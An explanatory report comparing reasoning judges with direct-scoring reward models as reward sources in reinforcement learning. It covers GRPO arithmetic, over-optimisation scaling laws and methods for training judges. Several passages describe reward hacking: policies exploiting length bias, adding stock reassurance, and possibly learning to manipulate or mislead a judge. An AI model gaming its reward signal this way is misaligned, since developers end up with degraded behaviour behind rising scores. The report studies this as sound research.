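# Reasoning judges as the source of reward in reinforcement learning: do they resist over-optimisation better than judges that score directly?

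## What does a judge do in reinforcement learning, and what is over-optimisation?

A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, each answer is given a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score is its reward. The score often comes from another model, called the judge. Some judges score an answer directly, while reasoning judges first write out a chain of thought (a passage of step-by-step working) and then give a score.

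Over many updates, training moves the policy towards whatever the judge rewards. If the judge has flaws, answers can score highly without being good, and past some point the policy gets worse while its score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. A judge that works through an answer before scoring it may be harder to fool, but testing this requires some care about what a judge does in training and which judges to compare.

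### Where the reward comes from

Some tasks need no judge, because a program can compare a maths answer with the known result or run code against its tests. Most of what people ask of a language model has no such check. Nobody can write a program that decides whether a condolence letter has the right tone, or whether a summary kept the points that mattered. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) puts this lack of a reward first among the obstacles to using reinforcement learning on a wider range of language tasks. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that outside a few special domains, the criteria for judging a response are more varied and complex, and there is often no reference answer.

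Human feedback was the first way round this. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give the chosen answer the higher number. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

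A reward model trained only on comparisons can therefore score any single answer. It can replace the annotators while the policy is trained, when the policy produces far more answers than people could read.

Training a reward model on human preferences still takes tens of thousands of human labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced about half of that work with a model. People still judged which answers were more helpful (135,296 comparisons), but a language model chose the less harmful of two answers (182,831 comparisons), following a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than ones trained on human labels alone.

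In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The baseline was a model trained only to imitate example summaries. Human evaluators preferred summaries from a policy trained further on AI feedback to the baseline's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human feedback. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they tied. On harmlessness, AI feedback scored 88% and human feedback 76%. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. They also tried replacing the reward model with a language model that scored each answer during training. Evaluators preferred summaries from this version 60% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model was trained on the same labeller's judgements. One likely reason is that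 a reward model is trained on the initial policy's answers, and the policy's answers become less like those as training continues.

AI feedback is cheap and works, at least for the amounts of training in these experiments. But Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the policy is now trained towards one model's approximation of human values, so the reward inherits that model's blind spots.

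### The training loop

The loop is easiest to follow in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round goes like this:

1. For each prompt in a batch, the current policy samples a group of answers. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64.
2. The judge scores every answer.
3. The algorithm turns each score into an advantage, which measures how the answer did relative to the rest of its group.
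4. The algorithm changes the policy's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Then the updated policy samples new answers and the round begins again. Two mechanisms keep the policy from changing too sharply. The first sets a limit beyond which an update gains nothing by changing a word's probability further. The second penalises the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, typically the policy before training.

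The advantage is simple arithmetic:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the judge either accepts (1) or rejects (0) each of the eight answers in a group. If it accepts one, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.354, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.47 and each rejected answer gets about −0.35. If it accepts six, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.463, so each accepted answer gets about 0.54 and each rejected answer gets about −1.62. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. These standard deviations are calculated by dividing by seven. Dividing by eight would raise the accepted answers' advantages to 2.65 in the first case and 0.58 in the second, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.

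Adding a constant to every score in a group changes nothing, so a judge does no harm by being equally generous to all answers, only by being more generous to some than to others. A wrongly accepted answer also gets more reinforcement when fewer answers are accepted. If a judge accepts only one answer in eight and that answer is bad, it gets nearly five times the reinforcement that a good answer gets when six pass. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes more generally that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

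Some experiments use online DPO (direct preference optimisation) instead of GRPO. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the method. The policy samples two answers, a judge picks the better one, and the update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measured against a reference model. The judge doesn't need to give a numerical score. "Online" means that the pairs come from the current policy rather than a dataset collected in advance, which matters more as training goes on. *DeepSeekMath* compared a related method on fresh samples and on samples from the starting model, and found that the two did about equally well early in training but fresh samples gave clearly better results later.

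### Reasoning first, and comparing two

Judges differ in two independent ways. A judge may or may not reason before its verdict, and it either scores one answer by itself (pointwise scoring) or picks the better of two answers (pairwise comparison). People often conflate these by framing the choice of judge as chain-of-thought against pointwise. Liu and colleagues keep them separate in their classification of reward models, as does *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) in slightly different terms.

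Judges can be pairwise or pointwise, with or without reasoning, and all four combinations exist. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta used reinforcement learning to train both kinds of reasoning judge from the same 22,000 preference pairs. The pairwise judge reasons about two answers before naming the better one, and the pointwise judge reasons about a single answer before scoring it from 0 to 10. The direct scoring that Lee and colleagues tried is pointwise and uses no reasoning; it averages the numbers 1 to 10, weighted by the probability a model assigns to each. The labeller in *Constitutional AI*, in its basic form, is pairwise and picks option A or option B without reasoning first.

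| | Scores one answer | Compares two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict at once | Direct 1–10 score (Lee and colleagues) | Multiple-choice label (Bai and colleagues) |
| Reasons first | Pointwise J1 (Whitehouse and colleagues) | Pairwise J1 (Whitehouse and colleagues) |

Pairwise judges suffer from position bias, meaning that their verdict may change if the two answers are swapped. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by asking the judge twice, once in each order, and averaging the results. Pointwise judges don't have this problem because they see only one answer at a time. However, GRPO needs a score for every answer in the group, so pairwise judges need an extra step to turn their verdicts into scores. Online DPO can use pairwise verdicts directly.

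Reasoning also changes the signal, sometimes for the worse. When Bai and colleagues let their labeller think step by step, its reasoning usually stated which option it preferred, which pushed the final probabilities close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on those labels drifted towards extreme responses. The team got better behaviour by limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, which removed most of the confidence that the reasoning had produced.

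An experiment that compares a pairwise reasoning judge with a pointwise non-reasoning one changes two things at once, so its result can't be attributed to either alone. It also matters when the reasoning happens. In *Constitutional AI*, the labeller reasoned, but its labels were used to train an ordinary preference model, which scores answers without reasoning. That model supplied the AI part of the reward during reinforcement learning, so the policy was never scored by a judge that reasoned. The relevant case for resistance to over-optimisation is a judge that writes new reasoning about each answer the policy produces.

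### The rise and fall of the gold score

*Constitutional AI* also reports an early example of over-optimisation. Over-trained versions of the assistant answered harmful requests too harshly, or added the same reassurance to most of their replies, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Presumably such reassurance had earlier helped an answer win its comparison. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

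Measuring over-optimisation is difficult because it requires knowing the true quality of the answers at every stage of training, and human labels cost too much for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI avoided this problem with a method that later studies still use. They treated the scores of a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold judge, as the truth. The gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller judges, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised policies against the smaller judges. They used the gold scores during this optimisation only to track the answers' real quality, assuming that the gold judge itself could not be fooled.

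The training judge's score went up and kept going up. The gold score rose with it at first, levelled off, and then fell.

The team optimised against the judge in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The policy writes n answers, and the one the judge scores highest is kept. The paper gives the example of a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Out of 10 answers, a small judge gave its highest score, 0.23, to a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to an answer about tornadoes, which had a gold score of −0.34. Single questions are noisy, though (the top answer out of 30,000, about a pothole, got a good gold score again), and the clean curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

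Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and set the gold score to zero at the start. Then:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here α measures how quickly optimisation raises the gold score, and β measures how quickly the judge's flaws reduce that gain. Both coefficients depend on the judge. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, as the paper acknowledges. The team chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results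 for up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the judge, while β shrank steadily as judges grew. A bigger judge therefore let training go on for longer before the gold score began to fall, but did little to make early training more productive. More labels also helped, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger policy started out better and so gained less from training, but it didn't over-optimise any sooner. The KL penalty, which many developers rely on as a safeguard, acted like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point without improving the gold score at any given distance from it. This last result may depend on the training settings, according to the paper.

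Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls rather than levels off mainly because the policy produces answers unlike any the judge had trained on. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The judge learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well beyond the point where longer was better. If the judge's errors were only well-behaved random noise, some of the optimisation pressure would be wasted on selecting for noise, but gold quality would still rise slowly.

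The study used models from the now-dated GPT-3 generation. The team considered them too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately and warned that its laws might break once models could. Every judge in the study was a non-reasoning model that output a single number. But the shape of the curve has held up elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO-type training, which has no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold score.

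### How much optimisation a judge can bear

Gao and colleagues never found a tidy rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons to train the judge and a KL divergence budget of K for the policy, the gold score that the policy can gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

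The intuition comes from drawing many numbers from a bell curve and keeping the largest. The expected maximum grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. A divergence budget of K lets a policy act as if it were picking the best of about e^K answers. But it can pick well only among answers that the preference data helps to rank, and M comparisons help rank only a limited number. The tighter of these two limits determines the gain. The three authors prove an upper bound of this form and show that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of it.

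In practice, this means that the divergence budget should grow like the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget misses some of the possible improvement, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Ignoring constants, doubling how far a policy can usefully diverge requires squaring the number of comparisons.

To test the law, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each trained judge, using up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest judge, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that judge don't clearly distinguish the two logarithmic forms. The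 square root's advantage was clearer for the larger judges. The pattern also held when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

This is good evidence about how much optimisation a fixed set of comparisons can support, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning as developers practise it. The team trained no policies. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, which keeps the search close to what that model already produces. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from where the last one ended, so the policy can move much further from its starting point. They name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

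The judges in this study were non-reasoning judges too. Their model family can reason, but the team switched reasoning off and had them output a number. The proof assumes that the comparisons are the only source of information about which answers are good. A judge that solves the maths problem itself before marking the policy's solution has another source, so the upper bound doesn't necessarily apply to it. Reasoning could therefore let a policy train for longer before quality declines, but this argument isn't evidence that it does. A judge can also reason its way to a wrong score, and a policy can learn which answers cause this.

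## How does a judge reason before it scores, and how is it trained to?

The judges that Gao and colleagues tested were scalar reward models, the simplest kind to build. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number, and train it on preference pairs. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small:

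loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards the right order. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so it doesn't fix their overall level. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative Reward Models* that this can make the later reinforcement learning harder. To deal with this, developers often subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which has much the same effect.

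A scalar reward model reads an answer and outputs a score. It can't write out any reasoning first, and running it again on the same answer gives the same score.

### From a number to a verdict in words

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) built a judge that keeps the language model's ability to write. It reads a maths problem and a proposed solution, followed by "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next word. They trained the judge by ordinary next-word prediction on solutions they already knew to be right or wrong. They also mixed in correct solutions for it to reproduce, so that it practised solving problems as well as marking them.

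This judge doesn't reason yet, but because its verdict is now a word, it can write other words first. The team's second version checks the solution step by step before answering yes or no. In one example, a man signs up for Hulu and Disney Plus at $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution uses $10 as the price of both services together, so it charges $8 after the discount instead of $16. A scalar judge gave this solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning judge calculated the correct price, found the mismatch and gave it 0.0015.

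That score is an average over 32 separately written checks, since any one of them may contain a mistake. A harder example is a competition problem given to a judge trained only on grade-school maths. The solution simplifies −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2 instead of 3x/2 − 13. The scalar judge gave it 0.827 and the reasoning judge 0.438. The second score is only slightly below one half, so presumably a fair number of the 32 checks missed the error. Zhang and colleagues used these judges to pick the best of many solutions, and didn't train a policy on the scores.

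Mahan and colleagues applied the same idea to preferences in general. Their judge reads two answers to any prompt and writes "A" or "B", with or without reasoning first. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this set-up doesn't require each answer to have its own score.

### The case for reasoning

Reasoning lets a judge check for flaws it might otherwise miss, but doesn't ensure that it checks. Mahan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for two animal species that live in the ocean and gets one answer that names two and another that names three. Their trained judge reasoned that the user had asked for two and chose the answer that gave two. The same kind of model without this training also wrote out its reasoning, but it went through helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and counted the extra species in the longer answer's favour.

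Another argument for reasoning judges is that they can write more when a case is hard. *Reward Reasoning Model* points out that most reward models use about the same amount of computation on every input, whether the right verdict is obvious or takes several steps to work out. How much a reasoning judge writes also depends on its training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of one judge on reasoning of different lengths, and the three versions' reasoning averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens (words or pieces of words). Because the reasoning varies between runs, developers can also run the judge repeatedly and combine the results, which is pointless with a scalar model.

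None of this guarantees that the reasoning is good. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier judges' reasoning was often superficial and didn't help them judge reliably. Much of the design work since then has gone into what the judge writes before its verdict.

### What the judge writes

In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced EvalPlanner, a judge that splits its reasoning into a plan and its execution. The plan sets out how to assess answers to the prompt, and might include criteria, a reference answer or, for code, tests. The judge then applies the plan to both answers and names the better one. For the training data, the team had a model write each plan from the prompt alone, so that the plan would describe a method and not a conclusion. However, the finished judge is given both answers from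 the start, so an answer could still influence the plan.

One of their examples contains what looks like a small mistake. The prompt describes "a French pub called The Phoenix" and asks for only its name and type. One answer also gives the location and price, and the other gives only the name and "pub". The judge's plan lists the type as "French pub", so the judge marks both answers down for omitting "French" and correctly picks the shorter one. The mistake doesn't affect the choice here because it counts against both answers equally, but an answer that said "French pub" would get an undeserved advantage.

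Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek built DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes its own principles for each prompt, then critiques the answers, then scores each one from 1 to 10. It can judge a single answer or several. Before building it, they tested whether principles help, and found that GPT-4o's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons hardly changed when it wrote its own. When the team kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.8%, and for the weaker Gemma-2-27B it rose from 59.1% to 68.0%. Some of this gain may come simply from using the correct verdicts to select the principles. Still, the results suggested that a judge needs to learn which principles to write, and the team trained DeepSeek-GRM to do so.

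In *RM-R1*, the judge first classifies the task. For a reasoning task such as maths or code, it solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its own solution. For a chat task, it writes a rubric (a list of criteria), weights each criterion, justifies these choices and then assesses both answers against the rubric. Aouad and colleagues' limit doesn't necessarily cover a judge that solves the problem itself. But this judge reads both answers before solving the problem, so a persuasive wrong solution could lead it to the same wrong result.

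In J1, Whitehouse and colleagues prescribed less of the reasoning and let training shape it. Their judges learned to outline criteria, write a reference answer and recheck whether each answer was correct. These are largely the steps other teams had built in by hand.

### Prompting and imitation

The simplest way to get a reasoning judge is to prompt a language model to act as one. A typical prompt, from *Reward Reasoning Model*, instructs the model to compare two answers on accuracy, helpfulness and a few other criteria, ignore their order and length, and explain its judgement before naming a winner. Mahan and colleagues found that prompting an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason raised its agreement with preference labels from 52% to 68%, while trained judges of the same size reached about 74%. A prompted judge applies whatever standards it already has, since it has not been trained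 on the preference labels.

Distillation trains the judge on a stronger model's reasoning. Chen and colleagues gave a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a sample of preference pairs with known winners and asked it to explain why each winner was better, so the explanations justified a verdict that was already fixed. They added the label to the end of each explanation and trained the judge to reproduce the whole text. About 8,700 examples were enough for this stage. Liu and colleagues at Meta instead had gpt-oss-120b score about 164,000 answers itself, reasoning before it gave each score, and trained the judge to reproduce both the reasoning and the scores.

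A judge can also learn from its own reasoning. In a method called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), the judge assesses many labelled pairs, and developers train it on the reasoning that ended in the right verdict. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a judge that guesses is right half the time, so a lot of bad reasoning ends up in the training data. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they generated checks for their maths judge, so they gave the model that wrote the checks a correct solution to compare against. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek gave their judge the right verdict as a hint, but it sometimes cut its critique short, especially on reasoning tasks.

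Training a judge on its failed reasoning as well as its successful reasoning helps. When Mahan and colleagues trained a judge only on its successful reasoning, its agreement with labels was 67.4%, no better than prompting. When they used DPO to favour successful reasoning over reasoning that led to the wrong verdict, agreement rose to 73.9%. Saha and colleagues trained EvalPlanner in a similar way, with five plans per prompt and eight executions of each plan. After one round of plain imitation, they ran two rounds of DPO, the second on new reasoning generated by the improved judge.

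### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

The third route treats the judge as a policy in its own right. One step of training goes like this:

1. The judge receives a prompt and two answers, one of which has a label saying it is better.
2. It writes several judgements, each with its own reasoning and verdict.
3. A simple program gives each judgement a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.
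4. GRPO makes the full text of the successful judgements more likely, including the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues and *Reward Reasoning Model* both use this reward. Whitehouse and colleagues give 0 for a wrong verdict, which is equivalent once GRPO has standardised the rewards. In every case the program checks only the verdict, so bad reasoning that reaches the right verdict gets the full reward. Some later work therefore trains on the reasons as well.

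The labels can be synthetic. Whitehouse and colleagues reused the prompts and answer pairs that Saha and colleagues had built. For maths problems, the worse answer is one with a wrong result. For chat prompts, a model slightly changes the user's request and answers the changed version, and that reply becomes the worse answer to the original request. This method needs no annotators, but it produces only one kind of bad answer for each kind of prompt. *Reward Reasoning Model* used about 420,000 pairs, drawn from existing preference data, GPT-4o's labels and questions with checkable answers.

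To discourage position bias, Whitehouse and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and rewarded it only when it was right both times. A similar idea failed in Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their bonus doubled the reward of every correct verdict in a group if the judge's majority verdict was right in both orders. But GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so doubling them all leaves the advantages unchanged. With six correct verdicts out of eight, each correct one gets an advantage of 0.54 whether it earns 1 or 2. Raychev and colleagues noticed this and don't credit the bonus with any of the judge's improvement.

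Whitehouse and colleagues also trained their pointwise judge on pairwise labels. The judge scores the two answers separately, and both judgements receive a reward if the better answer gets the higher score. This avoids having to collect numerical scores from people, who find it much easier to say which of two answers is better. But scores of 9 and 1 receive the same reward as 6 and 5, so training fixes only the order of the scores, not the distances between them, which GRPO uses when it trains a policy.

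With numerical labels, the reward can depend on how close the judge gets. Liu and colleagues at Meta had their gold judge score answers from 0 to 9, and rewarded the judge in training as follows:

reward = (81 − (judge's score − gold score)²) / 81

The 81 is the largest possible squared error. If an answer deserves 9, a score of 7 earns (81 − 4)/81, or 0.95, a score of 5 earns 0.80, and a score of 0 earns nothing. A judgement with no valid score gets −1. Even the small penalty for a near miss can matter, because GRPO only uses differences within a group. If four judgements give the answer 9 and four give it 8, their advantages are about +0.94 and −0.94, the same as if half the verdicts had been right and half wrong.

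Most of this judge's skill seems to have come from distillation. The team found that reinforcement learning mainly stopped it from rambling or repeating itself. These faults spoiled 5–10% of its judgements before reinforcement learning and less than 1% afterwards. Raychev and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge 60.0% of the time with prompting alone, 60.7% after STaR, 64.7% after distillation from a 32-billion-parameter model, and 83.2% after GRPO.

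The choice of teacher probably explains much of this difference. Meta's team trained its judge to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, which taught it the standards it would later be measured against. Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge that gives verdicts without reasoning, so they had to take the reasoning from a different model, whose preferences in stories may not match the gold judge's. Their judge was first trained directly on the gold judge's standards during reinforcement learning, which used the gold judge's labels.

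Chen and colleagues used both distillation and reinforcement learning to train an ordinary chat model as a judge. They found that reinforcement learning alone didn't bring out the model's full ability, and that distillation alone tended to tie the judge to patterns in the examples. They skipped distillation for models that had already learned to reason. *Reward Reasoning Model* also uses no worked examples of judging, but its judges started out as models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. J1 is better evidence that distillation isn't strictly necessary, because it started from ordinary Llama models and had no worked examples to imitate.

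### Turning a verdict into a reward

GRPO needs a number for every answer, but online DPO can use pairwise verdicts directly. Raychev and colleagues, who use online DPO, run the judge on each pair of answers in both orders. If the two verdicts contradict each other, they discard the pair. If one verdict is unreadable, they use the other. The judge presumably contradicts itself most often on close calls, so this filter would leave fewer of them for the policy to learn from.

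A pointwise judge already gives a number, but a whole number from 0 to 9 is coarse, and eight answers of similar quality may all get the same one. GRPO then learns nothing from the group. Liu and colleagues at Meta therefore use the expected score, which weights each possible score by the probability the judge gives it. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.2, the reward is

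7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.3 + 9 × 0.2 = 7.7

An answer with a slightly better chance of a 9 now gets a slightly higher reward.

Reasoning makes the expected score less informative. Once a judge has written that an answer deserves an 8, it gives 8 a probability near 1, and the expected score is close to a whole number again. Bai and colleagues met the same problem in *Constitutional AI* and limited how extreme the probabilities could be. The score is still uncertain, because another run of the judge might reach a 7, but it takes several runs to show this. Zhang and colleagues average over their 32 checks, and Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek add up the scores from several runs. With eight runs on a scale of 1 to 10, the total can take 73 different values instead of 10. Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar model, which scores without reasoning, to predict which critiques are correct, and used it to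 guide how the scores were combined.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, think it is wrong to use a pairwise judge's probabilities as rewards. They trained a scalar judge and a reasoning judge on the same preferences. The reasoning judge was much better at ranking answers, but when they used the probability of its verdict as the reward, the resulting policies were only slightly better than those trained with the scalar judge. They instead use the judge only to compare answers. It compares every answer in a group with every other, and an answer's reward is its number of wins.

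For GRPO, this count of wins gives the same signal as the win rate that Liu and colleagues at Meta used with their pairwise judges, which is the number of wins divided by the number of opponents. An answer that beats five of its seven opponents has a count of 5 and a win rate of 0.71, but GRPO standardises rewards within each group, which makes the two identical. The average win rate in a group is always one half, however good the policy becomes, so the Meta team tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

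Wang and colleagues add two ways to correct for an unreliable judge. They run each comparison several times and take the majority verdict. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, they drop the least supported verdicts until a consistent order remains.

They argue that the number of wins also reflects how much better one answer is than another, which is doubtful. Suppose seven of eight answers are about equally good and the eighth is terrible. A pointwise judge might score the good answers 8 and the terrible one 2, which produces advantages of +0.35 and −2.47 respectively. A strict ranking gives the eight answers 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins. The good answer ranked seventh then gets an advantage of −1.02, close to the terrible answer's −1.43, so the policy learns to avoid it. If the judge's choices among the good answers are inconsistent, their win counts are closer together and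 the problem is smaller, but forcing the results into a consistent order brings it back.

Their other version avoids most of this. The judge compares each answer with a fixed set of reference answers, called anchors, written by a model that doesn't change during training. Seven equally good answers should beat about the same anchors and get about the same reward. A policy that beats every anchor probably has nothing left to gain. Wang and colleagues say the anchor version takes less compute, but that is true only when there are few anchors. *RankBuffer* (2026) reimplements both versions with groups of eight answers and seven anchors, which works out at 28 comparisons for every pair in the group and 56 with anchors.

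Wang and colleagues measured policies on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares the policy's answers with a baseline's. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored 35.8% when the reward was the probability of the verdict, 38.7% when it was wins within the group, and 39.4% with anchors. Taking a majority of eight runs raised the anchor version to 41.3%. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, ranking added 4 to 5 points. Removing the judge's reasoning while keeping the probability reward lowered the score with the larger judge and raised it with the smaller one, by a point or less in each case. In this set-up, the method of turning verdicts into rewards mattered more than whether the judge reasoned, so an experiment may find no benefit from reasoning because of how it converts verdicts into rewards. Since a language model also decides the benchmark, the gains may partly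 reflect a style that language models rate highly.

Other methods need fewer comparisons. *Reward Reasoning Model* computes Elo ratings, as in chess, and can compute them from a sample of the possible pairings. It also runs knockout tournaments, which need only seven comparisons for eight answers but are better suited to finding one winner than to ranking all the answers. The method in *Reasoning Arena* (2026) starts comparing answers as soon as the policy finishes them. Some answers then face weaker opponents than others, so raw win rates would be misleading. The method instead converts the reasoning judge's choices into a numerical strength for each answer using the Bradley–Terry model, which has also been used to train scalar reward models on human choices.

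### Where developers use reasoning judges

An early example is deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that Guan and colleagues published in 2024. Liu and colleagues at Meta describe it as a successful use of reasoning models as judges in safety training. They also cite 2025 work by Ma and colleagues in which a reasoning judge did better than a rule-based checker on reasoning problems whose answers are hard to verify mechanically.

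In Tencent's *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026), a generative reward model compares the policy's answers with a reference answer during the reinforcement learning stage for general tasks. The judge treats the reference as the correct answer when a question has a known one, but uses it only to compare meaning in creative writing. It can also call external tools, report on length and check whether an answer meets the task's constraints. It belongs to a system with more than 30 scoring services across 16 areas, including a reward model for hallucinations in long documents. According to the report, the judge can also take in chains of thought on multi-step problems, but this wording leaves unclear whether it writes its own reasoning before its verdict.

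EvalPlanner and J1 come from Meta, and DeepSeek-GRM comes from DeepSeek. The papers present these judges as research, and publishing a judge isn't evidence that the company uses it to train the models it releases.

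## Do reasoning judges agree better with reference labels on fixed tests?

Training a policy against a judge takes a lot of compute, so developers usually test the judge first on a fixed set of labelled answers. A judge's static accuracy is how often it agrees with the labels. The best-known test is RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, so random guessing is right about half the time. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) lists RewardBench's four parts as Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The pairs include answers chosen to mislead a judge, correct and buggy code, and requests that a model should or shouldn't refuse.

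*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that no earlier test had used. In most parts, the judge must find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. Five parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u"), maths, safety and staying on topic. The sixth uses questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, the judge should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

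### The same model with reasoning on and off

The cleanest way to measure the effect of reasoning is to switch it on and off in the same model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) did this with three small Qwen3 models, which have both modes. The models judged each pair of answers in RewardBench in both orders. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

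| Model size and mode | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, no reasoning | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| 0.6 billion, reasoning | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| 1.7 billion, no reasoning | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| 1.7 billion, reasoning | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| 4 billion, no reasoning | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

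For the largest model, reasoning raised the average from 79.1% to 89.7% and used about 1.8 times as much computation. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Combining several non-reasoning verdicts tripled the computation but added only 0.9 points, and putting seven worked examples in the prompt multiplied it by about eight but added only 4.5 points. Reasoning also helped across 23 languages, raising the 4-billion-parameter judge's average from 75.6% to 84.5%.

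Reasoning also turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones. On Chat Hard, the largest model judged 22.5% of the items correctly only with reasoning and 4.0% correctly only without it.

Safety was the exception. The 4-billion-parameter judge reached 95.3% with a written rubric and no reasoning, compared with 87.7% with reasoning and no rubric. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, since whether a refusal is correct depends on a specific policy.

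The smallest model scored below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety even with reasoning, which the team takes as a sign that very small models can't judge hard cases. Unreadable verdicts probably explain some of the shortfall. With reasoning on, 7.0% of the model's Chat Hard verdicts and 4.3% of its Safety verdicts were unreadable. If those were counted as wrong, its readable verdicts were right almost exactly half the time, so it was guessing rather than doing worse than chance.

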